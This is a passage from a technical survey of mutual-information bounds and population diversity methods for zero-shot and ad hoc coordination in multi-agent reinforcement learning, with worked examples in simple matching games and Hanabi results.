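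McAllester and Stratos's main theorem covers the more usual case, in which the method has only $N$ sampled pairs to work from. The ceiling there is higher, at $2\ln N+5$ nats for 99% confidence, so certifying 20 nats requires at least about 1,800 pairs. The figure of 500 million applies to the first setting, which they call awkward. In both settings, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the mutual information to be certified.

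Neither limit applies when the designer already knows one of the relevant distributions. Suppose an agent draws one of a billion equally likely codes, and a classifier confidently identifies the code from the agent's behaviour in several thousand new episodes without a mistake. This certifies close to 30 bits of mutual information. The designer chose the code distribution, so $H(z)$ is known and only the classifier's average score has to be estimated from data.

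### Why trajectories are harder than single actions

An agent with five actions can't reveal more than $\ln5\approx1.6$ nats in one step, so the logarithmic limit hardly matters. Over 20 steps it can reveal up to 32 nats, and a bound that high would need roughly $e^{32}$, or 80 trillion, samples. With six codes, the information is at most $\ln 6\approx1.8$ nats however long the trajectory is. The limit matters when both variables can take many values, as when a designer measures how much an agent's trajectory depends on its partner's, or replaces a handful of codes with a continuous representation.

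A method with a low ceiling may also learn an incomplete representation. In *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) point out that a network can pick out the true next frame of a video from a random sample by tracking only a few objects. Training then does little to make it represent the rest. The same could happen with partners, since telling one partner from 63 others takes at most 6 bits, and those bits may come from a superficial habit instead of the partner's convention. *Decomposed Mutual Information Optimization for Generalized Context in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) deals with the same $\log K$ cap for a learned description of the task.

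Even an exact average over codes can give the wrong mutual information if it is taken at each token rather than over the whole trajectory. *UpSkill* rewards a language model for each token (roughly, each word) that is more probable under the current code than under the average of all $N$ codes. The average weights the codes equally at every token, and the reward is the sum over tokens. If the model always writes A under one code and B under the other, each token adds 1 bit, so ten tokens add 10 bits, although the code holds only 1 bit and the first token has already revealed it. The sum is therefore an upper bound on the trajectory's information, and it rewards the model for repeating the same signal. Multiplying each code's token probabilities over the whole answer before averaging would fix this, using only numbers that the method already computes.

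### A floor for maximising, a ceiling for minimising

If training raises a lower bound to 1.5 bits, the true information is at least 1.5 bits, even if the bound is loose. Raising an upper bound gives no such guarantee, because training can widen the gap between the bound and the true information instead of adding information.

With few fresh codes, MRA's objective can heavily reward a tiny gain in predictability. Suppose training makes each of the A/B agent's codes 99.9% reliable instead of 99%. The true information rises by 0.07 bits, from 0.92 to 0.99, but the estimate with one fresh code rises by 1.7 bits, from 3.2 to 5.0. Using more fresh codes quickly shrinks this distortion, and computing the exact sum over six codes would remove it.

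For minimising, the argument runs the other way. Some objectives reduce $I(c;a\mid o)$, the dependence of an agent's actions on its counterpart. Pushing down a lower bound might achieve nothing except a worse classifier. An upper bound is safe here, and the agent's known policy makes one available:

$$I(c;a\mid o)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{\pi(a\mid o,c)}{q(a\mid o)}\right]$$

Here $q$ predicts the action without seeing the counterpart. In the repeated A/B game, a player who copies a random partner's last move has 1 bit of dependence. If $q$ correctly gives each letter a probability of 0.5, the bound is also 1 bit. If $q$ gives A a probability of 0.9, the bound is 1.74 bits. Errors in $q$ can only raise the bound, so a bound of 0.1 bits would mean that the true dependence was at most 0.1 bits.

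### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods give up the guarantee of a bound to get closer to the true value. Ryu and colleagues add a class to InfoNCE for the case where none of the candidates is the true match. This lets the network learn the probability ratio itself, which InfoNCE learns only up to an unknown factor. Putting the learned ratio into the definition of mutual information gives a much less biased estimate. The better estimate didn't improve the representations in their experiments, however, so it may not produce better agents either.

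Mutual information also appears in reinforcement learning as empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence its future. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, estimate it from recordings of earlier behaviour, without running the agent. They learn a model of the future states that each of $K$ skills would reach, and average exactly over the skills. This removes the bias from sampling skills, but the result is the mutual information under the learned model, which may be higher or lower than the true value.

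Like other mutual-information measures, the one used by Garg and colleagues saturates once the skills are distinguishable. If neither the skills nor the environment is random, its maximum is $\gamma\log K$. The factor $\gamma$ appears because the sampled "future" state is sometimes the current one, which reveals nothing about the skill. To counter the saturation, Garg and colleagues add a fixed amount of noise to the actions, so that nearby paths overlap and the measure reflects how far apart the skills end up. Adding noise might also help with a policy set whose codes differ only in a superficial detail of behaviour, provided that detail is small compared with the noise.

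*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) checks a learned estimator against a direct calculation that counts how often each action leads to each next state. Counting works well when every action has many trials, but it is biased upwards when there are few. For example, if ten actions have no effect, and an agent tries each once and happens to reach ten different states, counting gives an estimate of 3.3 bits of control when the true value is zero.

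*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared three broad classes of estimator and found cases in which each beat the others. Classifier-based estimators have trouble when the mutual information is large. Diffusion-based estimators, which compare how two distributions change as noise is gradually added, have no built-in ceiling on their estimates. But *MMG* (2025) reports that one of them, MINDE, seriously underestimates high values because neural networks smooth over the sharp features it has to learn. *MIST* (2025) instead trains a network on synthetic distributions whose mutual information is known. The network also estimates its own uncertainty, which would be useful for checking a finished agent. If any of these estimates were used as a training reward, the agent might learn to exploit the estimate's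 errors.

### When the classifier lags behind the agent

A valid lower bound can still be a poor guide for training. In skill discovery, the usual reward for reaching a state $s'$ under code $z$ is $\log q(z\mid s')-\log p(z)$ (*VendiRL*, 2025). With ten equally likely codes, the reward is $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits when the classifier $q$ identifies the right code with certainty.

Suppose the agent tries something new under the same code and reaches a state that it never visits under any other code. A fully trained classifier would again give a reward of 3.3 bits, but the current classifier has never been trained on this state. If it spreads its probability evenly over the ten codes, the reward is zero. If it assigns the state to another code and gives the right one a probability of 0.01, the reward is −3.3 bits. The agent therefore gets more reward by returning to states that the classifier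 already identifies correctly, and if it stops visiting the new state, the classifier never gets the data needed to correct its prediction.

The cause is the gap between the bound and the true mutual information, which tends to be widest where data are scarcest. An agent that maximises the bound moves towards behaviour for which the bound is tight, which may not be the behaviour with the most mutual information. A second convention could therefore look worthless to a team when the agents first find it. MRA's action term avoids this problem because it uses the policy's own probabilities rather than a trained classifier.

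### Conditions for a tight bound

- **Classifier bound:** the learned probabilities equal the true ones in every situation that occurs, including new ones. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) notes that the bound tightens as the classifier approaches this point.
- **Upper bound:** the learned overall distribution equals the true average over codes or counterparts.
- **$I(g;a\mid o)$:** the program sums over every code with its correct probability and uses the current policy. With sampled codes, the value is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples.
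- **$I(m;g\mid o)$:** the classifier is exact, and the formula uses $H(m\mid o)$. This equals $\log_2|\mathcal{M}|$ only if the games are equally likely and the observation reveals nothing about them.

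## How many policies must the set contain?

Even an exact information term can't help an agent whose policy set is too small to include the policy it needs. Zhang and colleagues state two requirements on the set's size. For zero-shot play, the set needs at least as many members as an ideal set with one equilibrium for each evaluation game, so three evaluation games need at most three joint strategies. Theorem 1 requires far more members, at least as many as $\hat\Pi$, the set of joint strategies with a NashConv of at most $\varepsilon$ in some training game.

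No finite number of codes can meet the requirement in Theorem 1. If both players in the A/B game choose A with the same probability, from 95% to 100%, NashConv is at most 0.09. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\hat\Pi$ therefore has infinitely many members. Other games have the same problem, because a small enough change to an equilibrium barely alters NashConv.

The continuous codes that Zhang and colleagues suggest would technically satisfy the requirement, but the number of policies would mean little. A continuous code could select every probability of choosing A between 95% and 96%. That set is mathematically as large as the set of all probabilities, but it doesn't contain "always B".

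### From counting to covering

The covering number is a more useful measure of size. It is the smallest number of policies such that every target policy lies within a tolerance $\delta$ of at least one of them. The distance can be $\kappa$ from Theorem 1, the L1 distance between two policies' action probabilities at the observation where they differ most.

Suppose a lamp in the A/B game shows one of ten colours, both players see it, and they score 1 if their letters match. (The calculations for this lamp game are illustrative and don't come from a published study.) A policy lists the probability of choosing A for each colour. Raising that probability by 0.05 lowers the chance of B by 0.05, which makes an L1 distance of 0.1. At that tolerance, the ten values 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 are enough for each colour, because every probability is within 0.05 of one of them. Ten values for each of ten colours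 give $10^{10}$ policies. No smaller set would work, because each policy covers at most a ten-billionth of the space.

With two actions and $k$ observations, the covering number is $1/\delta$, rounded up, to the power $k$. For ten observations:

| L1 tolerance | Policies needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 |
| 0.2 | 9,765,625 |
| 0.1 | 10,000,000,000 |

The single policy in the first row tosses a coin under every colour. Any tolerance below 1 requires at least 1,024 policies, because there are 1,024 deterministic policies and no policy can be closer than 1 to two of them. MRA's experiments used a six-valued code, but in the lamp game six policies would always leave some target at a distance of 1 or more, so by this worst-case measure they would be no better than the single coin-tossing policy.

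The comparison sets a strict standard for MRA, since it requires a match for every conceivable policy. MRA's agents receive far more than ten observations, but a network tends to respond similarly to similar observations, and many of the possible policies would be useless in any game. If the only targets that matter treat all ten colours alike, ten policies are enough for a tolerance of 0.1. But narrowing the targets like this requires some knowledge of the unseen games.

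Designers can also cover the partners instead of the agent's own policies. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, study ad hoc teamwork, which means cooperating with unfamiliar teammates without prior agreement. They train one policy against whichever mix of training partners gives it the most regret, the gap between its return and the best possible return with the same partners. If every unseen partner is within $\delta$ of a training partner, the worst regret rises by at most

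$$\delta\,T^2\,r_{\max}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward per step. The return of any fixed policy changes by at most half as much.

Because of the factor $T^2$, longer episodes need a smaller tolerance and therefore more training partners. In one round of the lamp game, a tolerance of 0.1 limits the change in return to 0.05. Over 20 rounds, the length of an MRA episode, the limit is 20, which is the whole range of possible returns. Keeping the change below 1 would require a tolerance of 0.005 and about $10^{23}$ training partners, even if partners reacted only to the lamp.

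Regret can rise by much less than the limit. Villin and colleagues tested their method in a three-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They trained with nine partners and tested with 512 random ones, each within 0.5 of a training partner. The formula allows regret to rise by 22.5, although no player can earn more than 15. The worst regret measured rose from 3.79 to 4.35. However, a random sample of partners may miss the worst case, and the theory gives no additional guarantee about the average.

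A low worst-case regret also doesn't mean that the agent coordinates well. In a single round of the A/B game, a policy trained against both "always A" and "always B" can do no better in the worst case than toss a coin. Even when the training set covers the partners, the agent still needs to hold several policies or learn about its partner during play.

### Why the single-step objective stops rewarding size

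MRA's action term, $I(g;a\mid o)$, can't exceed $\log_2|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With two actions the limit is 1 bit, which "always A" and "always B" reach with ten lamp colours, as they did with two. An agent with all 1,024 deterministic policies also scores 1 bit, so adding the other 1,022 doesn't increase the objective.

A third code can even lower the score. If three deterministic codes are equally likely, at least two of them choose the same letter under each colour, so the information is at most 0.92 bits. Training can recover the full bit by never drawing the third code. With six codes, three copies of "always A" and three of "always B" would be optimal.

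Adding more actions helps only a little. With five actions, the mutual information is at most 2.32 bits, and five codes, each with its own fixed action, reach that limit regardless of the number of observations.

A designer can raise the ceiling by rewarding information about the whole trajectory $\tau$, as MAVEN does. The term $I(z;\tau)$ can reach $\log_2|Z|$, where $|Z|$ is the number of codes. If an episode of the lamp game shows each colour once, the agent's actions reveal its entire policy. In that case, 1,024 equally likely codes give 10 bits if they all select different policies, but only 1 bit if they select just two. If each episode shows only three colours, the actions can distinguish at most eight behaviours, so the ceiling drops to 3 bits.

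This version requires more computation. An exact value needs the probability of the whole episode under every code, and sampled estimates are subject to the logarithmic limits that McAllester and Stratos proved. Training is also harder because the reward for being distinguishable depends on a long series of actions, and it may be unclear which of them produced it.

Unlike the single-step term, trajectory information can also reach its maximum without both letters appearing under every colour. Suppose only the letter chosen under the red lamp affects the score. Half of the 1,024 policies choose A under red, so 512 codes could all differ, and reach their maximum of 9 bits, without any of them choosing B there. Guaranteeing both letters under red would take 513 codes, whereas the single-step term at its maximum guarantees them with only two. One remedy would be to reward both kinds of information.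 A set of opposite pairs, whose two members choose different letters under every colour, would maximise both.

### Counting best replies

In *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) define a coverage set as a set of policies that contains a best reply to every possible teammate policy. A minimum coverage set is one that would no longer be a coverage set if any policy were removed.

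The set can be small even when there are infinitely many possible partners. A partner in the one-round A/B game may choose A with any probability from 0 to 1, but the best reply is always A if that probability is at least a half and always B otherwise, so two policies cover every partner. Rahman and colleagues note that in an environment with finitely many states and actions, the deterministic policies form a finite coverage set. The lamp game therefore needs 1,024 policies instead of ten billion. It needs all 1,024 because each is the only best reply to a partner who follows the same convention.

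Checking every policy in a large coverage set is impractical, so Rahman and colleagues approximate the minimum set with an algorithm called L-BRDiv. It trains a fixed number of pairs, each with one agent policy and one teammate policy. Every pair has to score well together, and better by a set margin than either member scores with anyone from another pair. The algorithm adjusts the weight on each of these requirements during training. These are the results in four two-player games, each with four training runs:

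| Game | Size of the minimum coverage set | Members that L-BRDiv found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated game with three actions | 3 | 3 |
| Meeting at one of four corners | 4 | 4 |
| Meeting at corners, with unequal rewards | 4 | 4 |
| Collecting three objects together | 6 | 5 in three runs, 4 in one |

The six policies in the last game are the six orders in which a pair could collect three objects. With ten objects there would be more than 3.6 million orders. L-BRDiv can search for the members of a set, but the designer has to choose the number of pairs in advance. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library, still includes L-BRDiv among the methods in its ad hoc teamwork benchmark.

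An agent that can accept slightly less than the best return may need fewer policies. In the corner game with unequal rewards, two agents score 10 if they meet at corner A or corner B, and 8 if they meet at C or D. They score 6 if one goes to A or B and the other to C or D, and nothing if one goes to A and the other to B, or one to C and the other to D. An agent that goes to A when its partner is at C therefore scores 6 instead of 8. If travel time doesn't matter, the policies "go to A" and "go to B" come within 2 points of the best reply to every partner who picks a corner, even at random. An agent that can accept a loss of 2 points therefore needs two policies instead of four.

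In their 2021 work on the geometry of skills, Eysenbach and colleagues posed the related single-agent problem of finding the smallest set of policies that includes an optimal one for every state-dependent reward function. They knew of no practical way to solve it exactly, and maximising information about states gives only an approximate solution.

*Foundations of Generative Solvability* (Song, November 2026) gives a more general theory. It considers a learner that gathers data about an unknown world and then picks one of $M$ stored programs, each of which succeeds in only some worlds. For every group of worlds the learner can't reliably tell apart, at least one stored program must succeed in all of them. For finite collections of worlds and programs, Song proved that $M$ is large enough for a given level of reliability if and only if it is at least a particular coverage number $K$, and that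 storing the choice takes $\log_2 K$ bits, rounded up.

We can apply Song's theorem, which isn't about games, by treating a partner with a fixed policy as an unknown world. If only the red lamp matters, two programs are enough, even though there are 1,024 different deterministic policies. Song also points out that checking pairs of worlds isn't enough, because any three of four worlds may share a successful program even when no program succeeds in all four. Finding the coverage number is as hard as set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together include every element. No fast general solution to set cover is known.

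### Codes, games and partners

The number of codes, the number of training games and the number of training partners are easy to confuse in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues varied only the number of training games. They trained MRA in the resource game with groups of 6 and 12 agents, then with 6, 9 and 12, then with 6, 9, 12 and 15. Agents trained on only two games did worse and still had trouble exploring.

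The result provides little evidence about how large a policy set should be. Going from two games to three filled a gap between familiar group sizes, and going from three to four extended the range, so even the effect of the number of games can't be separated from the effect of which games were used. Zhang and colleagues don't report an experiment that varies the number of codes.

More codes let an agent store more behaviours, and more training games give better evidence about which behaviours work in general. *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (2022) relates the number of available policies to the amount of training for a single agent that trains in a random sample of environments and is then tested in a new one from the same distribution. It bounds the loss in the new environment using the covering number of the available policies. With more policies to choose from,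 the agent needs more training environments to avoid picking a policy that did well in training only by chance.

The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. If returns lie between 0 and 1, about 530 randomly sampled games are enough to measure the average return of all 1,024 lamp-game policies to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. MRA trained on at most four games. These were picked by hand, and the agents were tested on group sizes outside the training range, so a guarantee based on random sampling wouldn't apply.

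*Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022) develops a similar theory for training partners. It derives a bound on how a robot will perform across a population of partners after training with a sample of them. In simulations with 10, 20, 30 and 40 training partners, the robot always did at least as well as the bound. The bound applies only to new partners from the same population.

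The set doesn't need a separate policy for each training partner. The method in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) groups training partners by behaviour and trains one specialist policy for each group, so a hundred partners who follow two conventions would need only two specialists. During play, a network infers which group a new partner belongs to and selects the matching specialist.

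Partners that adapt are harder to sample because their next move may depend on the whole history of play. A repeated game with two players and two actions each has $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible histories after ten rounds. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (2024) shows that the number of examples an agent needs to imitate such partners grows exponentially with the length of the game. The agent needs far fewer examples if each partner does nearly as well in the long run as it would have with its best fixed action, and if any two partners cooperate about as well as they would in some equilibrium where no other outcome is better for everyone. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) restates the problem for AI systems that have to cooperate with an existing population, such as people.

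### The cost of choosing

An agent with more policies has more to search through. Suppose it tries each of $K$ fixed policies $n$ times with a fixed partner, returns lie between 0 and 1, and it keeps the policy with the highest average. If every average is within 0.1 of the truth, the chosen policy is within 0.2 of the best. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray by chance, makes this at least 95% likely if

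$$2K\,e^{-2n(0.1)^2}\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln(40K)}{0.02}$$

| Policies | Trials of each | Total trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 220 | 440 |
| 6 | 275 | 1,650 |
| 1,024 | 532 | 544,768 |

The number of trials needed per policy grows slowly as policies are added, so the total grows slightly faster than the number of policies. For six MRA agents with separate codes, the 46,656 combinations would take about 34 million episodes. Halving the permitted shortfall to 0.1 would quadruple the number of trials.

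The bound allows for very noisy returns, so many agents can manage with fewer trials. If the partner and the policies are deterministic, as in the simplest A/B game, one trial of each policy is enough to identify the best one. An agent could also save trials by dropping clearly bad policies early.

Watching the partner can take far fewer rounds than testing policies. In the lamp game, seeing the partner's letter under a new colour rules out half of the remaining conventions, so an agent that has seen the partner's choice under every colour knows which of the 1,024 policies to use. If the colours appear at random, this takes about 29 rounds on average, compared with more than half a million trials in the table.

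With direct evidence like this, a larger set can make the choice easier. In one of Song's examples, a learner takes noisy measurements of a number between 0 and 1 and must name it to within 0.2, so each stored answer suits a range 0.4 wide. The number could stand for a partner's habit, such as how far to the left it walks. Three answers can cover all the possibilities with neighbouring ranges overlapping by 0.1, while six can have overlaps of 0.28. Wider overlaps make a small measurement error less likely to lead to a wrong choice. When the permitted failure rate is low, Song's formula implies that six answers need only about an eighth as many measurements as three.

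All these calculations assume that the partner stays the same while the agent learns about it. If the partner adapts, a policy's return may depend on which policies the agent tried earlier, so repeated trials of it may not measure the same quantity. Suppose one partner permanently stops cooperating if the agent's first move is A, and another does so if it is B. Each partner would have cooperated with the right fixed policy, but neither move is a safe opening with both, and further trials can't undo a wrong one. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner in a repeated game, even if each partner is guaranteed to cooperate with some fixed strategy.

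## Does a more diverse set of training partners help with unseen ones?

Designers can also use a diverse set of policies for training. They build a population of varied partners, then train one agent to respond well to all of them. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes this as the usual population-based approach to coordinating with unseen partners.

Suppose the A/B game lasts ten rounds. An agent that trains only with "always A" learns to play A every time, which scores 10 with that partner and 0 with "always B". An agent that trains with both can learn to choose its first letter at random and then copy its partner's last letter, which scores 9.5 on average with either partner.

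If two agents each copy the other's last letter and they start with different letters, they swap letters every round and never match. The best response to a population of partners that don't adapt can therefore fail with a partner that does. This is a reason to also train the final agent with copies of itself.

### Three early methods and one quantity

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, reward a population of $n$ agents for the entropy of its average policy $\bar\pi$. Let $u$ be the index of a member, with every member equally likely. At each observation, the entropy splits exactly into

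$$H(\bar\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(\pi_i)+I(u;a\mid o)$$

Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) rewards the entropy of the population's average policy. This entropy is the sum of the members' mean entropy and an information term, which measures how much an action reveals about which member took it. MEP gives both terms equal weight. In the A/B game, a population with one member that always plays A and one that always plays B has an entropy of 1 bit. Two members that each pick A or B by tossing a coin have the same entropy, even though neither follows a convention.

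Zhao and colleagues started from the members' mean entropy plus the average KL divergence between members, rather than from this split. They proved, correctly, that the entropy of the average policy never exceeds that total. They preferred the entropy of the average policy because it takes less computation and can't become infinite, whereas the KL divergence between "always A" and "always B" is infinite.

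Their measurements in Overcooked, where two players cook and deliver soup, show that part of the bonus can come from individual members acting randomly. On one layout, raising the weight on entropy from 0 to 0.05 raised the population's entropy from 0.99 to 1.79 nats, the maximum for six actions. With five members, the mutual-information term can't exceed $\ln5\approx1.61$ nats, so at least 0.18 nats of the entropy must have come from members' own randomness.

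The final agent trained with early, middle and finished versions of each member, and most often with the hardest partners. Paired with a model of human play, it outscored agents from five other methods on all five layouts. With people recruited online, it had the best average score of the methods compared, about the same as two people playing together. Removing either the entropy bonus or the extra practice with hard partners lowered its score with the human model.

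Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, compare members by whole trajectories instead of single actions. Their objective, TrajeDi, generalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence from each member's distribution to the population's average:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D\big(p(\tau\mid\pi_i)\,\|\,\bar p(\tau)\big)=I(u;\tau)$$

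This is the mutual information between the member's index and the trajectory, so it can't exceed $\log_2 n$ bits. TrajeDi adds a setting $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that controls how many neighbouring steps each comparison includes. At $\gamma=1$ it gives the divergence above. (The printed formula has an extra term in a sum over time, which only rescales the result.) At $\gamma=0$ it compares one action at a time and averages over steps.

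The choice of $\gamma$ matters when members differ trivially. Suppose two members play ten rounds and differ in only one action. Comparing whole trajectories gives a score of 1 bit, while comparing single steps gives 0.1 bits. Two members who always play different letters score 1 bit either way. A low $\gamma$ therefore gives little credit for an isolated difference, but a member who taps the table in every round would still count as fully different from one who never does.

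Lupu and colleagues tested TrajeDi in a game where one player picks one of ten rows and the other picks one of ten columns. Ten combinations give the full reward of 1. Two of them share a column, so a player who picks that column can succeed with either row. The other eight each have their own row and column. Two members of the training population can therefore differ and still both play perfectly with the same final agent only if they use the shared column. The diversity bonus led the final agents from all 50 training runs to that column, and they scored perfectly in cross-play. Agents without the bonus did little better than chance. Diversity helped here by leading separate runs to the same choice among equally good solutions, not by preparing an agent for every convention.

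In Hanabi, Lupu and colleagues started from agents trained with Other-Play. A final agent trained with a pool of them scored 23.66 in cross-play, and adding TrajeDi raised this to 24.09. The gain is small because the score was already close to the maximum of 25. Lucas and Allen (2022) note in *Any-Play* that the Hanabi test used modified rules to keep the computation manageable.

Any-Play has one of the players do the job of DIAYN's classifier. One player, the specialiser, receives a random code $z$ that selects its style of play. Its partner, the accommodator, doesn't see the code and learns both to recognise it from the specialiser's actions and to respond well. If $q(z\mid\tau)$ is the probability that the accommodator assigns to the true code given the trajectory $\tau$, $H(z)$ plus the average of $\log_2 q(z\mid\tau)$ is the usual classifier lower bound on $I(z;\tau)$.

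Lucas and Allen also objected to testing an agent only with partners from the same algorithm. They cited an experiment in which people playing Hanabi strongly disliked a bot with excellent cross-play scores and preferred one not optimised for cross-play. In their own tests, Any-Play agents did better than all the others when partners came from different algorithms. They note that this score depends on which algorithms are in the pool.

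### Many partners in one network

Training a separate network for every partner uses a lot of memory. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) put the whole population in one network. In their method, Scalable Population Training (ScaPT), a shared trunk processes the game history, and $K$ small submodules each choose actions for one member. Adding a member means adding a two-layer submodule. A separate main agent, with an ordinary network, learns to play with every member of the population.

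The diversity term is $I(a;u\mid h)$, where $u$ is the submodule and $h$ is the history. Over $N$ recorded moves, the estimate is

$$\hat I=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log p(a_j\mid u_j,h_j)-\log\sum_{i=1}^{K}p(i\mid h_j)\,p(a_j\mid i,h_j)\right]$$

This formula is correct, and it sums over every submodule, as MRA could have done with its six codes. But ScaPT doesn't optimise it. The probability $p(i\mid h_j)$ is hard to compute because the history is evidence about which submodule has been playing. The agents also choose the action with the highest estimated return, or Q-value. A tiny change in Q-values usually doesn't change which action they choose, so the formula gives no gradient.

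Hui and colleagues use a substitute:

$$\bar I=-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\;\sum_{i\neq u_j}Q(i,h_j,a_j)$$

When one submodule takes an action, training lowers the value that every other submodule gives to the same action in the same situation. A weight $\alpha$ balances this penalty against the ordinary objective of predicting returns accurately.

They say that raising the substitute also raises the information estimate, but their theorem proves much less. It shows that, for one recorded move, lowering one other submodule's value for that action while leaving everything else unchanged can't reduce that move's information term. The population's total information can still fall. Suppose two of four equally likely submodules choose A and two choose B, which gives 1 bit of information. If one A-player switches to B, the term for a move by the remaining A-player rises from 1 bit to 2, but the population's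 information drops to 0.81 bits. Recorded B moves would push the other way, so training may still find a good balance, but the theorem doesn't establish that it will.

The substitute can also improve without any change in behaviour, because a submodule that lowers its values for all actions equally still makes the same choices. Only the ordinary learning objective keeps the values realistic.

In two-player Hanabi, however, the penalty had the intended effect. Without it ($\alpha=0$), the probability that two members chose the same action quickly rose to 1, and the main agent did poorly with new partners despite good training scores. At $\alpha=1$, the members stayed different and the main agent did better. At $\alpha=10$, the members were no more diverse than at $\alpha=1$, and they played worse with copies of themselves. Unlike the published tests of MRA, this experiment removed the diversity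 term and kept the rest of the architecture. Other populations probably need such a term less, though, because the members here share a trunk and may converge more easily than separate networks.

Hui and colleagues tried six training schedules, and the one that trained the main agent only with the population worked worst. The best one paired the main agent with itself as well as with the population, which fits the problem of the two copiers.

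### Do larger populations help?

Hui and colleagues first varied population size in enlarged versions of Lupu and colleagues' matrix game. In the 50-action version, every method trained with a population of two did well in self-play but poorly in cross-play, though ScaPT's score dropped less than the others'. ScaPT's cross-play improved markedly with larger populations, in tests with up to 30 members, while the other methods' cross-play stayed poor. The paper reports these results only as plots, and they are hard to explain. Its published instructions build the game from five blocks, four of which offer an equally safe choice, and diversity alone can't lead separate runs to choose the same block.

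For two-player Hanabi, Hui and colleagues tested agents with partners from other runs of the same algorithm, and with 40 agents from four ordinary self-play methods. The three population methods each had five members and used the shared network:

| Method | Same algorithm | Other algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 3.96 | 7.68 |
| Other-Play | 14.94 | 13.48 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 23.80 | 3.80 |
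| TrajeDi | 15.95 | 14.13 |
| MEP | 20.09 | 15.64 |
| ScaPT | 20.77 | 15.95 |

Off-Belief Learning trains agents to treat earlier moves as if a random player had made them, which leads separate runs to the same policy. Its agents coordinate almost perfectly with each other but very badly with agents that follow other conventions. The population methods are more flexible, but the table shows no clear difference between ScaPT and MEP: ScaPT leads by 0.31 points when paired with agents trained by other algorithms, and the reported standard errors are about 3.

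Five-player Hanabi shows the effect of population size more clearly. Each cell gives the score with the same algorithm, then with other algorithms:

| Members | TrajeDi | MEP | ScaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.08 / 3.71 | 8.13 / 7.08 | 7.88 / 6.18 |
| 5 | 9.91 / 8.38 | 9.51 / 8.84 | 11.07 / 11.35 |
| 8 | 9.04 / 9.86 | 10.98 / 10.48 | 10.61 / 11.39 |
| 15 | 8.98 / 9.01 | 6.78 / 8.25 | 8.40 / 9.10 |

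Increasing the population from two members to five helped all three methods. Going from five to eight added little for ScaPT, and all three scored lower with fifteen than with eight. One possible reason is that every model trained for the same number of epochs, so each member of a larger population may have received less training. The drop may also be partly noise, since each method had only four training runs. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores tend to cluster at several levels instead of varying around one average, and that a few weak runs can distort the result.

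Hui and colleagues also compared the methods under a fixed memory limit. ScaPT scored 11.39 when paired with other algorithms, against 6.69 for MEP and 4.22 for TrajeDi. But the limit left the separate-network versions of MEP and TrajeDi with room for only one member each. A population of one has no diversity to reward, so this comparison measures memory savings rather than the quality of the objective.

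All of these partners were programs. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, note that Hanabi has had limited use in research on human–AI play because testing with people is difficult.

### Partners that fail with each other

Information terms reward any recognisable difference. LIPO, a method that Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul published in 2023, instead counts partners as different if they score badly together. In a simple form, it maximises

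$$\sum_i J(\pi_i,\pi_i)-\alpha\sum_{i\neq j}J(\pi_i,\pi_j)$$

where $J(\pi_i,\pi_j)$ is the return when members $i$ and $j$ play together. This handles the flourish game well. A0 and A1 match perfectly, so their total is $2-2\alpha$, while A0 and B0 never match and get the full 2. The designer doesn't need to know beforehand that letters matter and taps don't.

But members can also score badly together on purpose. Suppose one pair taps the table in the opening round, then plays A with a partner who tapped and B with one who didn't. Another pair never taps and always plays A. Over ten rounds, each pair scores 10 with its own kind, but a mixed pair scores 1. LIPO would treat the two pairs as very different, although both play A with their own kind. An agent that trained with them would learn the tap as a secret handshake, but would never meet a pair that coordinates on B. *Efficient Generation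 of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) reports that earlier work found both handshakes and self-sabotage in populations trained this way.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) offers a remedy called CoMeDi. The method sometimes starts an agent from a position reached partly with an outsider, then has the agent continue with its own partner for the normal reward. In the example, an agent that switches to B after a missing tap might now be playing with a partner who continues with A, so sabotage lowers its reward. CoMeDi also trains members one at a time while earlier ones stay fixed, which makes learning more stable. Another method, ADVERSITY, addresses handshakes in Hanabi by reinterpreting what players believe about hidden cards, so it needs a game with hidden information.

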